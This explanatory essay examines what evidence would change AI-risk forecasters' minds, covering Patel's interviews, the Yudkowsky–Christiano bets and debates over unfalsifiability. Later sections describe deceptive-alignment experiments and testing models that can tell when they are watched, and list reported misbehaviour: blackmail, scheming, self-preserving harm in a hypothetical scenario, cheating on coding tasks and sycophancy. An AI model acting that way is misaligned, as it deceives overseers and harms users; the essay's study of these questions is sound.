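# Asking AI risk thinkers what evidence would change their minds

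## What is a forecaster being asked for, and how did Patel's two guests answer?

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree widely about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some expect a system far more capable than humans to kill everyone, while others expect a difficult transition that humanity will probably survive. Since there is no past case to learn from, critics and interviewers often ask the forecasters to say in advance what they expect to see and what would change their minds. The best-known attempts to get an answer involve Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a series of written exchanges between them, and in 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed each of them at length.

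Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has worked since 2001 on what is now called alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI aims that do not lead it to harm people. He thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to solve it. Christiano led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and by 2023 ran the Alignment Research Center. He takes the same danger seriously but gives humanity much better odds. Patel hosts long interviews with AI researchers, economists and historians. He discussed his book *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*.

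Someone who asks a forecaster for "a prediction" may want any of four things. A probability is a number assigned to a claim, such as a 40% chance of some technology by 2040. It shows how confident the person is, but not what would change that confidence. A dated prediction specifies an observable event and a deadline so that others can score it later, and enough scored predictions form a track record. An update condition is an observation that the person says in advance would change their probability for a claim. It needs no deadline, and even someone who refuses to state numbers can offer one. A bet is the most demanding, because it requires two people who assign different probabilities to the same event, agree on how to settle it, and both expect to be around to collect.

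A correct prediction doesn't necessarily support the view of the person who made it. A pessimist could correctly predict that next year's chips will be faster, but this wouldn't be evidence for pessimism, because the optimists predicted it too. The relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on a rival view.

Suppose Anna thinks AI systems will by default learn to deceive their trainers, Ben thinks they won't, and an onlooker finds the two equally credible, which makes the odds 1 to 1. A laboratory is about to run an experiment that looks for deception. Anna gives it a 60% chance of finding some and Ben gives it 20%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The rule is to multiply the old odds by the ratio:

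new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A positive result therefore moves the onlooker's odds to 3 to 1, or 75% for Anna. A negative result has a ratio of 40% to 80%, or one half, and moves the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33% for Anna. Before the experiment, the onlooker sees a 40% chance of rising to 75% and a 60% chance of falling to 33%, which average out to the 50% they started with. So anyone who names an observation that would raise their confidence must accept that its absence should lower it, if only a little.

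Now suppose Ben also expects deception with 60% probability. The ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change. However widely the result is reported, it gives the onlooker no reason to prefer Anna to Ben.

### Yudkowsky, April 2023

Patel described the April interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), as four hours in which he tried to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone and Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. A little under halfway through, in a part headed "Predictions (or lack thereof)", Patel asked Yudkowsky for the odds that AI would kill or disempower all of humanity by 2025.

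Yudkowsky declined to put probabilities on timelines. He said he had refused for many years because his mind does not work in that format and every attempt made him stupider. He also thought the number would be useless, since he would pursue whatever plans remained open to him either way. He did give probabilities on other questions. Earlier in the conversation, he had said there was a more than 50% chance that GPT-5, then unreleased, would not end the world. Later, he gave better than a 10% chance that a narrow AI for enhancing human intelligence was technically feasible, if people looked in just the right direction.

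Patel said a concrete prediction could help establish a track record. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who bets on the world not ending will win every year until it ends, and asked, "What part of this is different for credibility than dollars?" This seems right as an argument against betting on the catastrophe itself. Someone who expects disaster in 2035 and someone who expects none both think 2024 will end normally, so getting through 2024 has a likelihood ratio very close to 1. But the argument covers only that bet, as Patel saw. He answered that it would be strange if a model in which the world ends and a model in which it doesn't made the same predictions until the end. Yudkowsky agreed, and offered the one bet he and Christiano had managed to find, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

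Patel then turned to existing evidence, suggesting that successive GPT models had improved gradually and that this should count in favor of people who expect gradual progress. Yudkowsky saw jumps in the same releases. He said the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen smoothly, but from the outside GPT-4 had suddenly acquired a batch of new abilities, and he knew of nobody who had predicted which ones would appear. The exchange is hard to score for either man, because each read the record in a way that suited his view, and neither could produce probabilities written down before the models came out, so there was no likelihood ratio to compute.

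Asked what could establish his track record before everyone dies, Yudkowsky said that this was hard because the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. He then described an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson had expected many specialised systems with human knowledge built in by hand, while Yudkowsky had expected a carefully crafted architecture that would learn from data. Instead, developers mostly stacked more layers onto a simple learning system. Yudkowsky concluded that the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than his own prediction had been, and that the writer Gwern Branwen had done better than either of them. He said that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also made better forecasts than he had, and conceded that he had not foreseen deep learning becoming the main paradigm.

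That is a track record of sorts, but it concerns how people would build AI, and using it to predict whether AI will kill them takes a further argument. Yudkowsky connected the two by saying that the people who had made better predictions than he had were not telling anyone they were safe.

Patel also asked why two decades of surprises had left the basic picture unchanged. Yudkowsky said that it had changed. Fifteen or twenty years earlier, he had talked about far more ambitious goals for the first advanced AI, and everything had looked more hopeful before AI became "giant inscrutable matrices". Patel replied that someone at 99% for doom would go to about 99.5% on learning that the problem is twice as hard, but only down to about 98% on learning that it is twice as easy. This is the odds rule again, with 99 to 1 doubled in the first case and halved in the second. Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic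 but said that good news of this kind is rare, just as a mistake in an engineer's model of a rocket does not usually make the rocket fly twice as far on half the fuel.

Yudkowsky did name a kind of favourable update. AI development might take an odd path on which the systems are visibly alarming, people are alarmed by them, and the world perhaps adopts more sensible policy. This is close to an update condition, but it is mostly about how people respond. A frightened public and a treaty would raise the chance of survival without changing his opinion of the technical problem. He also did not say how alarmed people would have to be, or which policies would count.

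Yudkowsky twice mentioned a second condition in passing. He would want to hear from anyone who had written down in advance which abilities would appear as language models grew, and had then used the same theory to make predictions about alignment. The second time, he imagined a theory that predicted all the properties of GPT-5, and said that if its author could also derive predictions about alignment from it, everyone else should perhaps "shut up for a while and listen". He added that this was flatly not going to happen. The condition is legitimate, but it gives an onlooker very little to watch for, because someone who thinks an observation almost impossible will hardly change their mind when it doesn't appear.

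Near the end of their discussion of AI, Patel said one reason he remained below 50% on doom was that Yudkowsky had not seemed willing or able to make predictions, short of doom, that would set his view apart from others. He compared Yudkowsky to an economist who says a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years but cannot name anything that will happen first.

### Christiano, October 2023

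Christiano gave numbers more readily than the other guest, but was also quicker to disown them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, recorded about six months later, Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. Christiano took this to mean capturing roughly a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and he gave a 15% chance of such an AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

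The figures are therefore odds that an extreme industrial capacity will arrive, not odds of catastrophe. They are not quite odds of human-level AI either, because Christiano thought that would have to come a few years earlier. He had worked them out six or nine months before and had not revisited them. When pressed on how they fitted together, he said "all these numbers are pretty made up", and noticed that his other guesses from the same conversation implied something more like 60% by 2040. He had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection.

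At about the 37-minute mark, Patel asked, in nearly these words, what evidence over the next few years would lower the 2040 figure to 20% or raise it to 60%.

Christiano named two things that would change his mind. One was how capable each new model turned out to be. Every time developers trained a system with ten times more computing power, he would compare the result with his expectation and shift his view a little. This answer is honest but vague, because he did not say what would count as a disappointing or an impressive model.

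The other was the economic value AI systems produce and how fast it is growing. Christiano thought extrapolation gets easier once AI is doing real jobs. A forecaster can then go from the jobs AI has already taken over to the next ones, rather than from the impression a chatbot makes to the automation of all research and development. But he acknowledged that by the time the trend is clear, "you're talking about two years from the end of days", or one.

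Patel had a different objection, that economic value might stay flat until it was too late. Chimpanzees growing gradually smarter, he argued, would be worth nothing to an employer until they were nearly human, and then suddenly a great deal. Christiano doubted the example. He thought fully domesticated chimps who were trying their best to be useful would already be worth something, and that their value would climb as they got smarter. But he also suspected that the gap between chimps and humans was smaller than the gap between one GPT model and the next, so he expected a fairly abrupt change with AI anyway. In the end he called both methods rough and kept wide error bars.

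A better guide to what moves Christiano may be what had moved him already. Late in the interview he went through his old forecasts:

| Year of forecast | What Christiano recalled expecting |
|---|---|
| 2011 | No "insane" AI within ten years, then a chance rising to about 1% a year |
| 2016 | None within five years, then 1 or 2% a year |
| 2019 | About 10% by 2030, and 25 to 30% by 2040 |
| 2023 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, the second probably too low |

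Every year that passed without such an AI counted heavily against one arriving by 2030, since few years remained, but AI's good progress roughly cancelled that out. A lost year mattered much less for 2040, so the progress raised the probability for that date. These are recollections, not records made at the time, but they describe someone whose view responds to events.

Patel got a more precise answer when he asked Christiano about a specific opponent. Carl Shulman, a researcher and earlier guest, expects a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, driven mainly by software. Patel asked whether Christiano and Shulman had found a crux, a question whose answer would move at least one of them. Christiano guessed that Shulman would give about 60% to a scenario that he himself gave 20 or 30%, and he traced much of the gap to diminishing returns. TheVITAL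 question is whether software becomes at least twice as efficient when AI systems double the research effort that goes into it. If it does, the process can sustain itself; if not, it fades unless hardware grows too. In most industries, doubling research yields less than that. In machine learning it had yielded roughly a fourfold gain, but hardware was also growing in those years, so the gain would probably be smaller if hardware were fixed. Christiano put the odds at 50-50. People can measure how much efficiency improves as research effort grows, and the result would favour one man's view over the other's.

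### Evidence about alignment

All of this concerns when powerful AI will arrive and how abruptly, and doesn't bear directly on whether anyone can make it safe. A steep rise in the economic value of AI would lead Christiano to expect powerful AI sooner, but it wouldn't show whether the outcome would be good.

Christiano did say what would reassure him about safety, but only over an hour later in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, when Patel asked instead at what point he would be comfortable with a company deploying a human-level AI. On alignment, Christiano asked for two kinds of evidence.

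The first is evidence that developers would catch a dangerous system before it did great harm. They would test it in many situations where it could do damage, such as when someone tries to recruit it or when other AI systems are turning on humans. Good behaviour in a test means little if the system knows it is being tested, so Christiano also wanted a check in which a model is trained specifically to tell apart matched cases from the laboratory and from real use. If that model can't, the tests probably resemble the real world closely enough to be informative. He expected this check to fail once models became capable enough, and researchers would then need to understand what a model was paying attention to.

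The second is evidence about whether dangerous misalignment arises at all, which researchers would gather by trying as hard as they could to produce it. In Christiano's example, they train a system to want as many paperclips as possible over the next five days, teach it in detail how its own training works, and then train it to collect apples. If it collects apples only while it believes it is in training, and goes back to paperclips afterwards, they have produced deceptive alignment in the laboratory. If they create ideal conditions and still cannot get the behaviour, that is some evidence of safety. Christiano thought they were more likely to get it, in which case reassurance would have to come from techniques that reliably detect or remove the problem, with a margin of safety large enough to carry over to deployed systems.

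This is the best answer in either interview to the question of what would change a forecaster's mind about safety, though Patel did not ask it that way. The experiment could produce deception or fail to, and either result would matter. But Christiano did not say how far a failure would lower his estimate of the risk, and he acknowledged real disagreement about how informative such experiments would be.

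In the same interview, he urged AI companies to adopt a more formal version of the idea, called a responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which test results would show that a danger is real and what it will do in response, including pausing if it cannot put the promised protections in place. Anthropic had already published one. Because the policy commits a company to an action, it can work even if the people who wrote it never agree on a probability.

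### What Patel has asked since

Patel has kept pressing guests about the future, though often for something other than what evidence would change their minds. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that his podcast usually involves haggling over timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), with some guests saying two years and others twenty. In an April 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, for example, he asked the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu when they expected AI that could simply replace a remote worker, and Erdil said perhaps around 2045. A listener cannot learn from that date alone what evidence would move the forecast to 2035.

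In February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, what his biggest update had been since they last spoke three years earlier. Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction that coding took. A guest answering this kind of question judges his own forecasts from memory, which is less demanding than being held to conditions he set beforehand. Another part of the episode, headed "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?", came closer to a bet, with a company's spending as the stake.

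By August 2026 Patel was also stating his own position. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he introduced a debate on whether human-level AI would quickly build something far stronger. He said he had long been sceptical because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold it back. Given those reasons, rapid progress without much new expert data should weaken his doubts, so he could name it as evidence that would change his mind. Four days before that episode, the podcast had released his essay "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning".

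## Why did Yudkowsky and Christiano settle on only one bet, and what did it show?

In their 2021 exchanges, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly about takeoff. Christiano had proposed a test in a 2018 essay, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When they spoke, the world economy was growing by 3 or 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano was predicting several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes.

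Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth a fortune, so companies would invest heavily in it and use it. He expected AI to take over AI research in the same gradual way, with capability doubling in a year, then in six months, then in three.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% until everyone died. He thought some processes have thresholds. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but runs away if each produces 1.001, and he believed a similar threshold had separated humans from chimpanzees. He also expected regulation to keep most of the value of weaker AI out of the economy. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay.

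Yudkowsky and Christiano expected very different long-run outcomes but nearly the same near future. Both tended to forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, and each thought the present world looked just as his own view predicted.

### The search for a bet

Christiano demanded predictions partly out of irritation. Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as the kind of event that surprises people like Christiano. Christiano thought rapid progress in Go was unsurprising because so few people had worked on it before. On 14 September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to claim such events as vindication has "got to be able to say something in advance". He offered to bet on almost anything and let Yudkowsky choose the topic.

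Yudkowsky replied, "You think in a different language than I do." The beliefs he held confidently were about what happens once AI is well past human level, and he compared the period before that to turbulence in the atmosphere. When Christiano suggested measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the vertical axis.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first looked for a bet about coding assistants. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes code, and Christiano guessed that its income would start small and grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. Christiano wanted a single number that one of them thought was too high and the other thought was too low.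 They also couldn't agree on what jumpy income growth would look like, and Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product.

They next discussed a bet on world economic growth, which Christiano thought very likely to reach 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. The payout was a problem because Christiano could win in any year, while Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

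Over the following days, they were better at naming evidence than at agreeing on stakes. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, the world would start to look a little more like the one Christiano expected, and that $10 trillion might be about 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. This was an explicit likelihood ratio, but for evidence that could only favor Christiano. In return, Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power. He then looked up the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found gains of ten to a hundred times on translation. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but expected such jumps to shrink as the field grew.

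In November Yudkowsky at first thought that EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, was a ten- or hundredfold improvement on DeepMind's MuZero. He wrote that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. Gwern Branwen estimated the gain at about fourfold. Christiano replied that performance on that benchmark had probably improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was unremarkable, and DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years didn't challenge Christiano's view and granted him a "Bayes point". Neither had written down probabilities beforehand, so nobody can say how much the result should count in Christiano's favor.

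In an online discussion that November, Christiano listed areas where he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky, including how often trends break and where AI profits would come from. But he said he didn't know whether betting was a good use of time, and that they might do better to agree to disagree. He also admitted that he had found Yudkowsky's commentary on his essay condescending and had wanted a nice way to show he was right.

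People who read the exchanges still disagree about whose fault it was that the two made only one bet. The alignment researcher Alex Turner complained that Christiano had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet, with almost no success. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had wanted the two to understand each other's views first, but had still spent hours looking for bets. The defender argued that Christiano was the one claiming to know the path AI progress would take, so he should have listed many predictions of smooth progress for Yudkowsky to bet against as a group. Turner replied that this left Christiano to take all the risk against a standard that existed only in Yudkowsky's head.

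Turner seems right about the original proposal, but it was easy to fix. Suppose Christiano had named twenty trends and expected eighteen to hold, and Yudkowsky had said fourteen without saying which would break. An outsider could have scored those forecasts, and Yudkowsky would not have needed a detailed story about any one trend. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the exchanges, suggested almost exactly this with a basket of AI benchmarks. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about agreeing on terms because he expected them both to consult the same data and arrive at the same number.

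### The Olympiad bet

The only numerical disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. Christiano restated the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

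Christiano proposed to keep score in bits of epistemic credit, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of one forecaster's view over the other's. He took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, which makes their probabilities of no gold 92% and 84%:

gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano

The payouts are unequal because both men thought a gold was unlikely, and Christiano thought it half as likely as Yudkowsky did. By his own probabilities, each man expected to come out slightly ahead. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit, and Christiano's was about 0.04. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were right every time, he would need nearly seventy independent bets like this one to build an average lead of 10 to 1. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio.

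An onlooker should update by less than even the single bit. Christiano originally wrote that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if an AI won gold. A reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them, while people really wanted to know whose general picture was right.

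Christiano said a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first update doubles his odds, so he was treating a gold as about twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. Because he gave a gold only an 8% chance, the lack of one should have lowered his 25% only to about 23.7%, and his 30% to about 28.3%.

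Christiano also said in advance that the bet would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, or about whether trends are a good guide, because AI at the Olympiad had almost no trend to extend. It also wouldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether companies will invest heavily in valuable ones, since few people worked on proving theorems and there was little money in it. These were the main things the two men had been arguing about. They settled on this bet because they happened to have different hunches about school mathematics, and Christiano called it a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

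### The result

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won his bit. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a reader reported under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest that year, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. It had come closer to happening in 2024, when Google's systems solved four problems, including problem 6. But Christiano's rule counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 counted instead. This exception applied in 2024, and Google's systems did not solve problem 3.

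Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would move in the same direction but by less. That is what happened, so the update he had promised was smaller than the full shift to 40% and 50%. An outsider would have trouble seeing even that smaller update, because in October 2023, when he spoke to Patel, he was already giving 40% by 2040 to an AI that could build a Dyson sphere, which would certainly count as transformative. Other evidence had taken him to the promised number almost two years before the bet was settled. His confirmation shows that he accepted the loss, but not how much it changed his view. The terms that Christiano published include no matching promise from Yudkowsky about what he would conclude from either outcome.

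Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the golds revealed little about AI progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated from 5 to 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 exam happened to have almost no problems between those AI could already solve and those far out of its reach. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the models were allowed only one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

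Christiano had worried about this kind of luck when he set the terms. He wrote that one of the four contests would quite likely be easy for a machine, and that this possibility made up most of his 8%. So the gold is weaker evidence of deep mathematical ability than it sounds. But Epoch was comparing July 2025 with May 2025, whereas the bet compared it with what the two men had expected in 2021. Models could already solve medium-hard problems by the spring of 2025, which was part of what Christiano had thought unlikely, so Yudkowsky keeps the bit.

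Yudkowsky's forecast looks less impressive when compared with other people's. When the bet was new, a trader on the prediction market Manifold described pushing the probability of a gold down from 58% to 40%. Anyone who stayed at 40% beat Yudkowsky's 16% by log₂(40/16), or 1.3 bits, which is more than his margin over Christiano.

By late 2026 AI had gone far beyond school contests. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) called it the most famous problem in mathematics in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

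The two men had discussed that theorem in September 2021, when Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of it before any great AI-driven growth might be evidence for his view. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year, and said two days later that he wouldn't find such a proof very surprising. Yudkowsky's gut figure for a proof before the end of the world was 40% if the end was about five years off, and 65% if it was further away. If these are treated as forecasts of the same event, the proof favours Yudkowsky by between 0.3 and 1 bit of evidence. But the events aren't quite the same, and since Alpöge worked alongside the model, people could argue over whether the proof was automated. The proof is one of the great results in the history of mathematics, but it is only weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

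### Two predictions without a bet

Christiano made other forecasts in September 2021 that Yudkowsky didn't take up. One, which had no end date, was that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. He believed Nvidia was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and that rivals such as Google would soon reduce that markup. He suggested TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as a comparison, although he noted it was not especially exposed to AI.

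He was narrowly right over the first year, when both shares lost more than a third of their value and Nvidia lost slightly more, but badly wrong over two years. By September 2023, Nvidia's share price had roughly doubled, while TSMC's had fallen by about a quarter. Nvidia's markup didn't shrink either. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to about 75% three years later.

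This miss has some bearing on takeoff. Christiano expects large leads to disappear as investment in a field grows, and Nvidia kept its lead through one of the largest investment booms in the history of technology. Yudkowsky had remarked at the time that the markup didn't seem to fit Christiano's view of the world. But he also said he had no counterprediction, and Christiano had warned him that without one he couldn't later claim to have been proved right. By that rule, Yudkowsky gets no credit for Christiano's forecast doing worse than the stock market's.

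In the other forecast, Christiano suggested that income from Codex might start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, built its coding assistant Copilot on Codex and began charging individuals $10 a month in June 2022. In October 2023 Microsoft reported more than a million paying users, which at that price comes to about $120 million a year. Even counting from 2021, Christiano's forecast implies less than $40 million a year by 2023.

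Christiano's forecast was too low by a factor of at least three, though he had offered the numbers loosely, as "maybe something like" the likely course. Yudkowsky had suggested betting on any outcome other than that forecast, and he would have won. He would also have won if Codex had flopped, so the win would have shown that Christiano's guess was too narrow, but not that AI progress comes in jumps. To test that, they would have needed to agree in 2021 on how sharp a rise in income counts as a jump, and the Codex bet had fallen through over that question.

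## Must a forecast of catastrophe make earlier predictions?

Yudkowsky's critics think his trouble finding bets points to a problem with the forecast itself. Their argument runs:

1. Anyone who understands AI well enough to foresee how it ends should be able to derive testable predictions about the systems that exist now.
2. The people who are nearly certain of doom have not done so.
3. They have therefore not earned their confidence.

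In 2024, when MIRI announced that it would campaign to shut down the development of advanced AI, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that its researchers rarely offered novel predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe, "making their theories of doom appear unfalsifiable". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count strongly against it. Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%.

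Barnett later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They didn't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, but they said that a theory of deep learning with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly, and had then insisted that both were compatible with their theory all along.

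### Is the ending easier to foresee than the route?

Yudkowsky rejects the first premise. He told Patel that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path, and some physical processes are like this. Someone who drops an ice cube into hot water knows it will melt, but not what shape it will have as it melts. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

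Barnett called Yudkowsky's answer a "cop-out", though he accepted that such cases exist. He said that chemists have strong evidence that a reaction will settle into a particular state, but that he had seen no comparable argument that AI must settle into a state in which humans are dead.

The physical cases also allow many earlier predictions. Anyone who knows why ice melts can predict that the cube will shrink and the water will cool, and can check the temperature with a thermometer. Another participant in the 2024 discussion gave the example of an asteroid. An astronomer who expects an impact may not know the asteroid's colour, but should know where in the sky to look for it beforehand. This seems the right standard. A forecaster can decline to predict things the theory has no bearing on, such as next year's chatbot revenue, but should be able to predict something that can be checked before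 the catastrophe.

One of MIRI's defenders answered that Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that people would one day fly, without knowing how. In the same way, the defender argued, human brains prove that intelligence is possible, and we have no reason to think they are the limit. Barnett agreed, but said the argument supports only the claim that superintelligence could be dangerous, not an 80% chance that it kills us.

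The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had made a similar demand of Yudkowsky in a 2021 debate that MIRI published. Yudkowsky's case relies on expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. The two spent most of an hour on Ngo's request for successful predictions made with the theory.

Yudkowsky said there were few novel predictions, because people had usually already reached the same ones by common sense. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. He thought no other theory of the mind specifically implies this, but nobody is impressed because everyone already knew it. Ngo replied that evolution had also led scientists to many novel predictions, and that a theory with such strong implications for the future should imply something we can check today. Yudkowsky said he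 would love to have such predictions, but there were only two major examples to reason from, natural selection and humans, and everyone already knew how those had turned out.

Ngo called this a large warning sign, because people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He didn't think it refuted the theory, and old data can still favour one theory over another.

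Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about AI, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities and divide its resources accordingly. Researchers can look for this in current models, but finding it would barely change the estimated odds of doom. An optimist might expect it too, since a good assistant also has to plan.

Yudkowsky also had a reason for silence that most forecasters lack. In a later conversation with Ngo, he said he had specific ideas about how to build general intelligence, and that publishing them would do the world a disservice if they were right and make a bad argument if they were wrong. This excuses him from publishing designs, but he could still publish a cryptographic hash of a prediction. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone confirm, once he releases the text,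 that he hasn't altered it.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher whose views are a milder version of MIRI's, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that the word makes sense only when comparing two theories. If optimists and pessimists expect the same things until AI is able to take over, then optimism is so far just as untested as pessimism. He added that MIRI had disagreed with the many people who thought human-level AI was nowhere near, and that those people were being proved wrong. It frustrated him that they now accepted AI was coming and called the rest of MIRI's view unfalsifiable.

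Another participant, Martin Randall, thought this missed a difference. Suppose one theory implies that the sky is green, a second implies that it isn't, and a third allows either. Looking up will refute one of the first two but cannot refute the third. Kokotajlo replied that theories are rarely refuted outright, and that a theory which allows an event still loses a little support whenever the event doesn't happen.

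Those small losses can add up. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that each new model will be easy to make friendly, and a pessimist who won't commit gives 50%. Each model that proves easy to make friendly multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 90/50, or 1.8. If each model is an independent test, ten such results multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. If the pessimist had also given 90%, these results would not change the odds.

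Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying 90%. They wrote that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said so. They therefore expect friendly chatbots whether or not the underlying system is safe. This is consistent, but it means that friendly chatbots, the most plentiful kind of good news, can do little to change their minds.

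Alex Turner argued that MIRI's views must have been falsifiable all along, because any observation that made its researchers more confident could have gone the other way. A defender answered that people also change their minds by thinking, as mathematicians do. Another defender listed what had moved him, including the visible flaws in other people's plans for alignment, and from these he predicted that the field would still have no clear theory of alignment. Such a theory would therefore count as evidence that should make him more hopeful. But many optimists don't expect one either, because they think alignment can succeed without it.

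### What does bad behaviour by current models show?

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. An online appendix to their book has six items:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
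- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that one would expect this if AIs have "alien drives", but not if making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They said that all six behaviours are rare, and that all six are distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person.

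The two sides are using the evidence to compare different hypotheses. Suppose such a list had a 60% chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 60% if they have human ones, and 10% if AIs are easy to make nice. The list would then favor each of the first two views over the third by 6 to 1, but it would not favor either of those two over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares can use it against companies that promise AIs are easy to make nice, but it doesn't establish that the drives are alien.

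S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong who answered the essay line by line, suggested possible evidence of nonhuman drives. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post its messages online, which is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. also argued that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, because humans have committed genocide.

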